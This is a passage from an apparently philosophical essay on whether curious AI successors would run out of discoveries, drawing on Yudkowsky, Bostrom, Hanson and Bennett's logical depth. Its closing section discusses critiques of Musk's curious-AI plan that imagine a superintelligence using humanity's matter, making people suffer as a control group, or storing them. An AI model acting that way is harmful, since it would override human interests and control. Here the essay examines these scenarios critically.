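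Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) suggests that fun space grows exponentially with intelligence, though he admits he can't prove it. In *Complex Novelty*, he thinks much slower growth would be enough. Even if the fun space of a mind of size N grew only as N², no one could bear to stay at that level long enough to explore it all.

### Whether minds could keep growing

The reply works forever only if minds can keep growing in ways that let them work on new kinds of problems. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity could not really live forever, because after a few thousand years it would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To go on living it would have to grow, and Vinge wondered what the enlarged mind would still have in common with the original.

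Vinge probably meant that the mind he described would keep having thoughts of the same few kinds, or forget old discoveries and make them again. He can't have meant exact repetition, since even a very small memory has far more possible states than a mind could pass through in a few thousand years.

Yudkowsky says in *Complex Novelty* that there should be no largest mind, but he defers the argument. If he means size, this is false in a universe with constant dark energy, because any mind within the horizon has limited memory. That limit might not matter much. Sandberg and colleagues put the limit for a very large memory at about 10^69 bits. If fun space grows as N², with one problem for each unit, a mind that size would have about 10^138 problems to choose from and would run out of energy long before it ran out of problems.

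How fast fun space grows therefore matters more than whether minds have a maximum size. If it grows only as the logarithm of memory, as Rescher thought knowledge grows with information, a mind of 10^69 bits would have less than five times as many interesting problems as one of 10^15 bits, a rough figure for the human brain. The evidence doesn't show how fast it grows. Yudkowsky relies mostly on the difference between apes and humans, and a single comparison fits almost any rising curve. Humans also have an elaborate shared culture that apes lack, so brain size may explain only part of the difference.

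Minds could also stop gaining new kinds of insight well before they stopped growing. Yudkowsky notes that Egan seems to believe humans can already understand anything understandable, and Deutsch holds much the same view. If they are right, a larger mind could follow longer arguments, but no insight would be beyond us the way parity is beyond a chimpanzee.

If there is a largest useful mind, an agent that wants as much fun as possible has a reason to grow slowly. Suppose minds come in sizes from 1 to 1,000, and a mind of size N has N² interesting problems and finds all the problems of smaller minds trivial. An agent that goes straight to size 1,000 has a million problems to enjoy. One that grows one size at a time and finishes each level before moving on gets 1² + 2² + … + 1,000², or about 334 million. Yudkowsky instead expects that future minds will have to leave each level after exploring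 only a tiny part of it, and regards this as about as much tragedy as a better existence would need.

### Bostrom on interestingness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024) for a civilisation at technological maturity, which has already invented practically everything worth inventing. As Hammerton (2024) observes in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom tries out ideas and hedges on several important questions instead of defending a central thesis, so his forecasts are best read as suggestions.

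Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from leading a boring life. Advanced technology could abolish the feeling, as it has for Peer, but Peer's life would still be boring. On this view interestingness is at least partly objective, because people can be mistaken about how interesting their lives are. Bostrom considers the possibility that people value interestingness because their ancestors learned useful things by seeking out novelty. That would explain the preference without showing whether interestingness has any value apart from it.

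He forecasts that objective interestingness will probably peak around the time machines become superintelligent. It might stay at an unprecedented height for a decade or so, then gradually fall far below the level of even fairly stagnant periods in human history, because the most important discoveries may already have been made. The extraordinary pace of mathematics in 2026 is consistent with the first half of this forecast. The second half also assumes that the stock of important discoveries is small compared with what a superintelligent agent can find in a few decades.

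An agent could also combine ideas it already has. A thousand ideas make 499,500 pairs and about 10^301 possible combinations of any size. But Mill's problem applies here too, since most combinations of ideas are no more interesting than most sequences of notes.

The outlook is better for individuals. *New Book Summary* reports Bostrom's point that interestingness depends on scale: hardly anyone can contribute much of interest to the universe as a whole, but this needn't matter within a family or a town. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom admits that his lectures will probably give his students less of interest than the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. A baby learns a great deal from a xylophone, even though billions of people already know what it does.

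But a successor might not have individuals who learn separately. Another commenter on *Complex Novelty* suggested that once people can copy insights directly from one mind to another, an insight will have to be new to the whole civilisation to be fun. A larger population then leaves fewer first discoveries for each mind. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Bostrom asks whether astronomical numbers of people would exhaust the opportunities to be interesting. If there were a billion discoveries as important as natural selection and 10^20 minds, at most one mind in a hundred billion could be the first to make one.

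According to Alexander, Bostrom is unsure whether a person who lived for a billion years would exhaust all possible art, but suggests that they could change their criteria slightly whenever they did, so as to notice ever finer differences. Whether this solves the problem depends on whether they change what they can notice or what they care about. A wine taster who learns to tell two neighbouring vineyards apart has discovered a difference that already existed, whereas Peer has only come to care about table legs. An agent that allowed itself both kinds of change could never run out of interesting things, but only because it would count anything as interesting. If it valued important discoveries, it would have the same reason to refuse the second kind of change as to refuse to have its curiosity removed.

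Even drawing finer distinctions, as a wine taster does, has limits. Each new distinction takes more precise measurement and more memory than the last, and it may matter less.

Bostrom offers a more cheerful picture of a civilisation that has stopped growing, comparing its life to a kaleidoscope that keeps making new patterns within fixed rules. He also suggests that some pleasures renew themselves. Someone might exhaust Shakespeare after decades of study, but their 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one they drank a century earlier. These examples would comfort an agent that wanted enjoyment more than one that wanted to learn, because someone who understands a kaleidoscope's mirrors has little left to learn from its patterns, and a tea drinker isn't trying to discover anything.

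In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom's book asks how creatures like Bostrom might want to live, when it would be more interesting to know what far more capable creatures would do. He expects values to change a great deal. If he is right, a curious successor might be interested in things that bore us, or bored by everything we admire.

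### A formula for fun

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, tried to make the idea of fun space exact. They represent every possible mind x and every possible piece of information y as a string of symbols, and define a function fun(x, y) that is either true or false. It is true if

- mind x is able to turn y into knowledge, and
- either x has never done so before (novelty fun), or x enjoys the process itself (process fun).

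A biologist who finds a new beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Leonhard Euler had process fun when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many primes, about 2,000 years after Euclid proved it. Washing the dishes usually involves neither kind of fun.

One can imagine an infinite table with a row for each mind and a column for each piece of information. Fun space as a whole is infinite if infinitely many of the table's cells are "true", and a particular mind can have unlimited fun if infinitely many cells in its own row are "true". Ziesche and Yampolskiy say they cannot prove that either condition holds. They still expect enhanced minds to have enough to do, because such minds could reach more information even if every process became easy.

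The definition makes this conclusion too easy to reach because it counts any new piece of information as fun if the mind can understand it, although Ziesche and Yampolskiy themselves say that many novelties bore people. By the formula, someone who had never multiplied 845 by 109 would have fun learning that the answer is 92,105, and any mind that could keep multiplying forever would have infinite fun.

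A mind with a finite memory can find only a finite number of things novel unless it forgets. And because the function returns only "true" or "false", it can't represent diminishing returns, so discovering the double helix counts the same as discovering a new beetle.

### Logical depth

A better measure of interestingness would rank both trivial things and random things low. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM who later argued against waiting for a colder universe, proposed one candidate in *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988). An object's logical depth is, roughly, how long a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description. In a simple version, for a string of digits x,

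depth(x) = the least running time of any program that prints x and is at most K + s bits long.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and s is a small allowance for longer programs. Without the allowance, a program that was one bit shorter but ran a million times longer would make x look much deeper than it is.

A million zeros are shallow, because a very short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest program is little more than a copy of the list, and copying takes almost no time. A table of the correct result for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces is deep, because the rules of chess are short but working out the table from them takes an enormous amount of calculation.

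The measure also distinguishes between objects that hold the same information. The patternless digits of Chaitin's number Ω are shallow, but a full list of which programs halt is very deep, because computing it from those digits means running programs for longer than any computable limit. Mathematics therefore contains infinitely many objects that are neither simple nor random, some of them deeper than anything a civilisation could produce.

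Bennett proved that no fast process can turn shallow objects into deep ones, except with a very small probability. Depth therefore has to come from a long computation, or from something that already contains the results of one. The number of computing steps a civilisation can carry out limits how deep its creations can be, so a shortage of depth would reflect a lack of computation rather than a lack of things left to discover.

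Logical depth is an imperfect measure of how interesting something is, however. If a short rule scrambles a string of a million zeros a trillion times, and no shortcut exists, the result is deep because producing it from a short description takes a trillion rounds of scrambling. Yet anyone looking at it would find it no more interesting than static. Jokes and short poems can be fascinating even though they have very little logical depth, since a computer can print them at once. Depth also can't be calculated in general, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

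### Whether arbitrary puzzles satisfy curiosity

If nature ran short of interesting problems, an agent could make up its own. There are about 6.7 × 10^21 completed Sudoku grids, and an agent that solved one a second would need 2 × 10^14 years to finish them, about twice as long as ordinary stars will last. But many of these are the same grid with the digits relabelled or the rows rearranged, and only about 5.5 billion are essentially different. Solving those would take 173 years. A good player would learn most of the useful techniques long before then and spend the remaining time applying them.

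A commenter on *Complex Novelty* couldn't see why solving one more random mathematical problem was better than carving one more table leg. Yudkowsky had partly conceded the point in 2002. He proposed that future minds could attach their emotions to an ever-growing supply of new problems, but he admitted that a drive to solve Rubik's Cubes instead of eating would still be arbitrary. He didn't think anyone could yet know whether that difficulty has a solution.

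In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom discusses the related question of how people could find purpose in a world without real problems. They could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they choose the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into 18 holes and forbid themselves the easy ways of doing it. Bostrom acknowledges that these purposes might seem fake, because nobody needs the ball to be in the hole. He suggests that purposes become more real when other people care about them, as when a friend wants you to do something yourself.

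Curiosity is less vulnerable to this complaint than purpose is. A hole in one changes nothing outside the game, but the answer to a made-up question is as true as any other answer, and it may turn out to matter elsewhere. In 1736 Euler showed that nobody could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. The puzzle had no practical importance, but his solution helped start graph theory, which people now use to study computer networks and molecules. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat similarly helped start probability theory in 1654, when they worked out how to divide the stakes in an unfinished game of chance.

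These puzzles were worth solving because their answers helped explain other things. They fit well with Herrmann and Schmidhuber's idea of an interesting object as one that helps an agent compress what it already knows. By that standard, an arbitrary puzzle satisfies curiosity if its solution improves the agent's understanding of something else, and only occupies it if the solution helps only with more puzzles of the same kind.

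This standard would be hard to meet for an agent that already understood nearly everything outside its puzzles, but it may be too strict. Chess players have studied openings for centuries, and many find the subject inexhaustible even though it explains almost nothing outside chess. An idea from one opening often helps explain a position in another. A subject like that would offer little to an agent that wanted only to understand the natural world, but an agent that enjoyed structure for its own sake could stay curious about it for as long as new connections kept appearing.

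## What stasis would be, and whether a curious agent could avoid it

Stasis means only that nobody learns or makes anything new of importance, so some civilisations in that condition would look quite lively. A curious agent that ran out of new connections to find might not notice that anything had ended, and it could stay busy for as long as its energy lasted.

### Four settled futures

After a civilisation's rush of discovery ends, stasis could take three forms. In a fixed state, nothing the civilisation cares about changes any more. In a repeating cycle, the same sequence of events recurs. In endless variation without new insight, events never repeat exactly, but an observer who had watched for long enough would learn nothing from the rest.

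The remaining possibility is a slow decline, in which real discoveries come at longer and longer intervals. If the first took a year and each later one took twice as long as the one before, a civilisation a trillion years old would already have waited about 450 billion years for its next discovery. This isn't strictly stasis as long as the discoveries still matter, but almost no one would see one in their lifetime.

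Endless variation is the easiest of these futures to confuse with discovery. Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) explains why changing the details isn't enough. Someone who played the same level of a video game forever would be repeating themselves, even if the colours changed slightly each time. Yudkowsky counts something as novel only if it contains something to learn that earlier insights don't already cover, and the recoloured game doesn't.

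This standard would make everything boring if it were applied at every level. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game because each one is different, until it gains access to its own code and sees itself running the same few routines. He admits to a small fear, which he calls unreasonable, that fully understanding intelligence would bore him too, because every new problem would be one more thing to solve by being intelligent. He proposes looking for novelty at the middle levels. Low-level processes such as breathing and the switching of transistors have to repeat. A mind's most general habits, such as changing its beliefs when the evidence changes, should also repeat, but what it learns through them should be new.

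A commenter objected that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Yudkowsky also allows that aliens might judge novelty differently. Some might find the recoloured game new every time, while others might watch one day of one human life and take no interest in other humans. Whether endless variation amounts to stasis depends partly on who is judging. By the standard of a successor that values learning, though, the recoloured game is stasis.

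### What each insight costs

How soon discovery gives way to one of these futures depends on how quickly the computation needed for each new insight grows. Suppose an agent can perform 10^120 operations in total, roughly what estimates of the universe's capacity suggest, and its first insight takes one operation.

If each insight takes twice as many operations as the last, n insights take 1 + 2 + 4 + …, or 2^n − 1 operations, and the agent can reach 398 insights. If the nth insight takes n² operations instead, n insights take 1 + 4 + 9 + …, or about n³/3 operations, and the agent can reach 1.4 × 10^40 insights.

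| Cost of each insight | Insights from 10^120 operations | Insights from 10^123 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the last | 398 | 408 |
| 1 percent more than the last | 27,306 | 28,000 |
| n² operations for the nth | 1.4 × 10^40 | 1.4 × 10^41 |
| n operations for the nth | 1.4 × 10^60 | 4.5 × 10^61 |

The rate at which insights become harder matters far more than the total number of operations available, and the number needed for the first insight also matters little. If the first took about 10^24 operations, a rough figure for a human lifetime of thought, the agent could still reach 318 insights if each took twice as many operations as the last, or about 10^32 if the nth took n² times as many as the first. Models of economic growth can be just as sensitive to one parameter. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that in one standard model growth levels off if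 an exponent is slightly below 1 and goes to infinity if it is slightly above.

Doubling costs are what one would expect from blind search, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible explanations to test.

Finding a 1,000-bit theory by blind search could take about 10^301 tests. An agent that can build on partial success needs far fewer. If the theory divides into fifty parts of 20 bits, and the agent can tell when it has each part right, it needs at most about 52 million tests. But some problems allow no partial success. With a well-designed cipher, a key that is wrong in one digit produces gibberish, just as a completely wrong key does. How fast the effort of discovery grows therefore depends on how often problems in nature and mathematics allow partial success that the agent can recognize.

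The record so far doesn't show whether the effort needed for each new insight grows exponentially or linearly. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the period that Bloom and his colleagues studied, while the research effort behind each doubling grew about eighteenfold. That fits an increase of 15 percent per doubling, but it also roughly fits an effort proportional to the number of doublings so far. If each doubling counts as one insight and the first takes one operation, 10^120 operations would be enough for about 2,000 insights under the exponential pattern and 1.4 × 10^60 under the linear one.

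Moving to a new field could also reset the number of operations an insight takes. Crawford, in *It’s far too early to call “peak ideas”*, accepts that innovation slows down in some areas but thinks history shows that people keep finding new ones. Suppose that each insight in a field takes twice as many operations as the last, but the agent moves to a new field after every twenty insights. Each field then takes about a million operations, and the agent has enough for about 2 × 10^115 insights, far more than it could remember. This works only if there is always another field that is just as easy to enter, which nobody has shown.

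Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, thinks we can say very little about technology in the very long run. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, he finds some guidance in Martin Weitzman's model of new ideas as combinations of old ones. Combinations multiply so fast that a civilisation soon has more than it can test. It is therefore unlikely to run out of candidates, but how much work it takes to find a good one remains an open question.

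Even if the difficulty of new insights grows slowly, the extra insights may not add much of importance. If the importance of successive insights falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the 398 insights are together about 6.6 times as important as the first one alone, and the 1.4 × 10^40 insights about 93 times as important. The agent for which difficulty grows as a square makes more than 10^37 times as many discoveries, but their total importance is only about 14 times as great.

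### Hanson on the end of innovation

Robin Hanson has argued for many years that innovation must end. In *Limits To Growth* (2009), he calculates that if the world economy kept doubling about every fifteen years, it would be 10^200 times as large after ten thousand years. The galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes a similar calculation from his book *The Age of Em*, in which a million more years of growth at the last century's rates multiplies the economy by 10^3000. He understates his case there, since a fifteen-year doubling time would give a factor of about 10^20,000.

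The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value rather than matter, and that growth could continue inside simulations. In another Econlib post, he imagined a universe containing one person and one excellent virtual reality machine, where the person is a god inside the simulation. Caplan may be right about value, since no law of physics obviously limits how much someone can value an experience. But physics limits how much that person could learn, because the machine and its user both have finite memories.

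Hanson's calculations show that exponential growth has to stop, but not that discovery does. An economy that no longer doubled could still produce discoveries at a steady rate. In *The End of Possibility*, Hanson goes further and predicts that for trillions of years after growth has become very slow, possibilities "will be known and fixed". His reasons are that our physics is already nearly complete for most practical purposes and that a finite universe can't sustain our growth rates for a million years. Neither reason has much bearing on mathematics, because a slow supply of new theorems requires neither new physics nor a growing economy.

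In a more careful claim, Hanson accepts that our descendants will keep discovering new stories, works of art and theorems, because there are far too many possible combinations to exhaust. But he expects each new discovery to have close substitutes among billions of earlier ones, so creatures like us would gain little from it. He sets aside the value of novelty itself because he thinks it can't contribute much to economic growth, but that value is a curious successor's main reason to keep looking.

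He also doubts that competition would naturally produce creatures who gain more value from discoveries as they become rarer. If he is right, a civilisation of competing AIs might lose its curiosity long before it ran out of things to discover.

Hanson bases his prediction of a much earlier pause in innovation on a separate argument about falling birth rates. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he reasons that a shrinking population means a shrinking economy and fewer new ideas. He expects 60 to 90 years' worth of further innovation at the familiar pace, then a pause that could last for centuries. But he allows that cheap enough machines with human-level abilities could replace the missing people, so the argument doesn't apply to a civilisation of AIs that can copy themselves.

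### What a curious agent could do

An agent that saw stasis coming could ration its discoveries, forget them and make them again, or limit its intelligence. It could also change what it finds interesting, or remove its curiosity. Some of these options would preserve its curiosity, while others would replace it with something easier to satisfy.

An agent could ration its insights without making them any less real. With 398 insights to come and 10^50 years to live, it could allow itself one every 2.5 × 10^47 years. But if it slept between insights, it would have the same experiences in the same order, just on different dates. If it stayed awake, it would spend nearly its whole life refusing to find out things it wanted to know. Even a patient agent should collect fuel and evidence early, because stars waste fuel and evidence disappears over the cosmological horizon.

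An agent that forgot its discoveries could make them again and enjoy them just as much, but a recording of its life would show the same cycle repeating. An agent that wanted only the experience of finding out would lose nothing by this, but one that wanted to understand the world would have to destroy its understanding in order to regain it. In the essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky thinks that cutting out his knowledge of how intelligence works, along with all the memories that led up to it, would more or less destroy his existence as Eliezer.

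Forgetting also takes energy. Under Krauss and Starkman's limit, a civilisation could erase a memory of 10^69 bits only about 10^51 times, even if it did nothing else.

Having children achieves something similar without requiring anyone to forget. A civilisation that kept raising new minds could be full of people making discoveries, even if everything they discovered was already known to others.

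An agent that limited its own intelligence would find more problems difficult and take longer to run out of them. This helps if the agent would otherwise run out of problems before it ran out of energy. But energy will probably run out first, in which case a less capable mind wastes it. If the nth insight takes n² operations, an agent that needs twice as many operations for every insight ends up with about a fifth fewer insights. The agent would still be curious, so it would keep having reasons to lift the limit. People who solve crosswords without a dictionary accept a similar handicap, but they care more about solving the puzzle than about knowing the answer.

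If an agent changes what it finds interesting, the change could extend its curiosity, as training does for the wine taster, or replace it, as the exoself does for Peer. One test is whether the agent, before the change, would have recognised the new discoveries as insights. An agent that altered itself to be fascinated by recoloured pixels would fail this test, because it would have replaced its curiosity with a taste that trivial variation could satisfy.

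An agent that valued learning would lose its reason to keep its curiosity once nothing was left to learn, but it could never be certain that it had reached that point. It would do better to keep its curiosity and go dormant, leaving on an instrument that used few resources and would wake it if anything unexplained turned up.

### Whether stasis would be bad

The German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing would have been appalled by a civilisation that had found everything out. In *Eine Duplik*, published in 1778 as part of a quarrel about the Bible (Fine, 2020, *Lessing, Duplik*), he imagined God holding all truth in his right hand and, in his left, only the drive to seek it, on condition that Lessing would always be mistaken. Lessing said he would humbly choose the left. He thought that searching for truth enlarges our powers, while possessing it makes us passive, lazy and proud.

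Lessing's ideal is an odd one for a curious agent because it includes the condition that he would always be mistaken. A curious agent wants to find things out, and someone who is always wrong never does. Lessing's reason also concerns the effects of knowledge on human character. Perhaps another kind of mind could know everything without becoming lazy or proud.

Aristotle took the opposite view in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He thought it reasonable that people who know spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still inquiring. If he was right, complete understanding would be an achievement to enjoy, and there would be no reason to pity an agent that reached it.

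Someone who values having knowledge should make discoveries quickly, while someone who values seeking it has a reason to wait. Suppose a civilisation will last a trillion years and has a thousand discoveries to make. If it makes them all in the first thousand years, it will have each one for almost the whole trillion. If it makes one every billion years, it will have each one for only about half that time on average, but it will have something left to discover for almost the whole trillion.

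Most people probably value both understanding and the continuing search for it. If so, stasis would be a real loss even for a civilisation that had understood everything, but much worse for one that had stopped caring in its first century. The two might look the same once settled, so one can't judge a settled future without knowing what came before it.

### Whether this counts against AI successors

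Our human descendants would live within the same cosmic horizon as AIs, draw on the same energy and study the same mathematics, so exhaustion is not an objection to AIs in particular. AIs would probably reach it sooner, but the difference would be tiny on a cosmic scale. If AIs took a thousand years to do what would take humans a million, the gap would be about one part in a hundred million of the time until the last ordinary stars burn out.

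AIs might still suffer more from stasis than humans would. If they shared every insight instantly, they would miss the experience human children have of discovering for themselves what others already know. Humans also value friendship, family and much else that could continue when there was nothing left to discover. An AI successor that found life worth living only because of its curiosity would have less left to value. But AIs needn't be like that, since their designers could give them separate lives and other things to care about.

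Falling returns do more to weaken the argument that AIs should replace us because they would discover more. Suppose that AIs could make each discovery with a thousandth of the operations that human descendants would need. If each discovery takes twice as many operations as the last, humans with 10^120 operations would make 398 discoveries and AIs would make 408. Ten more discoveries would be a poor reason to replace us. If the nth discovery takes n² operations, AIs would make ten times as many discoveries as humans, and the argument is stronger. Even then, people might get most of those discoveries by working with AIs instead of being replaced by them.

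### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk hopes that curiosity would give a superintelligent AI a reason to keep people around. Launching the AI company xAI in July 2023, he argued that to such an AI "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He told Patel in February 2026 that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, and that Mars is boring by comparison, just a bunch of rocks. He made the argument again in an interview with the writer Walter Isaacson that aired in October, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克发出惊人预言* (凤凰网, 2026).

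Patel asked why an AI wouldn't prefer to turn humans into something else. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would yield only a few more robots, all alike, and would lose the information about how people might evolve. He has a point that the AI would gain little. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI would need only a slight interest in people to leave them that much. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that even an AI that valued fascinating things could find far more fascinating uses for the same matter and energy. Musk's comparison with identical robots doesn't answer this, because the AI could build a great variety of new minds.

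The argument also has a problem if the AI loses interest. Scott Alexander, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), expects that an AI curious about human flourishing would eventually learn a lot about it and want to study something else. He compares this to scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, observed the results, and went back to less pleasant experiments. Humans may stay interesting for longer than rats because they keep inventing things, but a mind that far exceeded ours might predict most of their inventions and so find few of them surprising.

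The AI's interest also wouldn't guarantee good treatment while it lasted. Alexander suggests that the AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group, or scan everyone and run simulations that use fewer resources instead. Some ways of prolonging curiosity look worse when the AI is studying people. An AI that rationed its discoveries might keep humanity in storage between studies, and one that forgot and relearned might run the same human history again and again.

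If the AI exhausted every subject, curiosity would no longer give it a reason to protect people or to use their matter for another experiment. What happened to them would then depend on its other goals. The danger might be greater earlier, when people no longer interested the AI but other questions were still open and energy was growing scarce. A curious AI could then value even the little sunlight that falls on the Earth more than the planet's inhabitants. An AI that cared about people for their own sake would still have a reason to leave them that sunlight.
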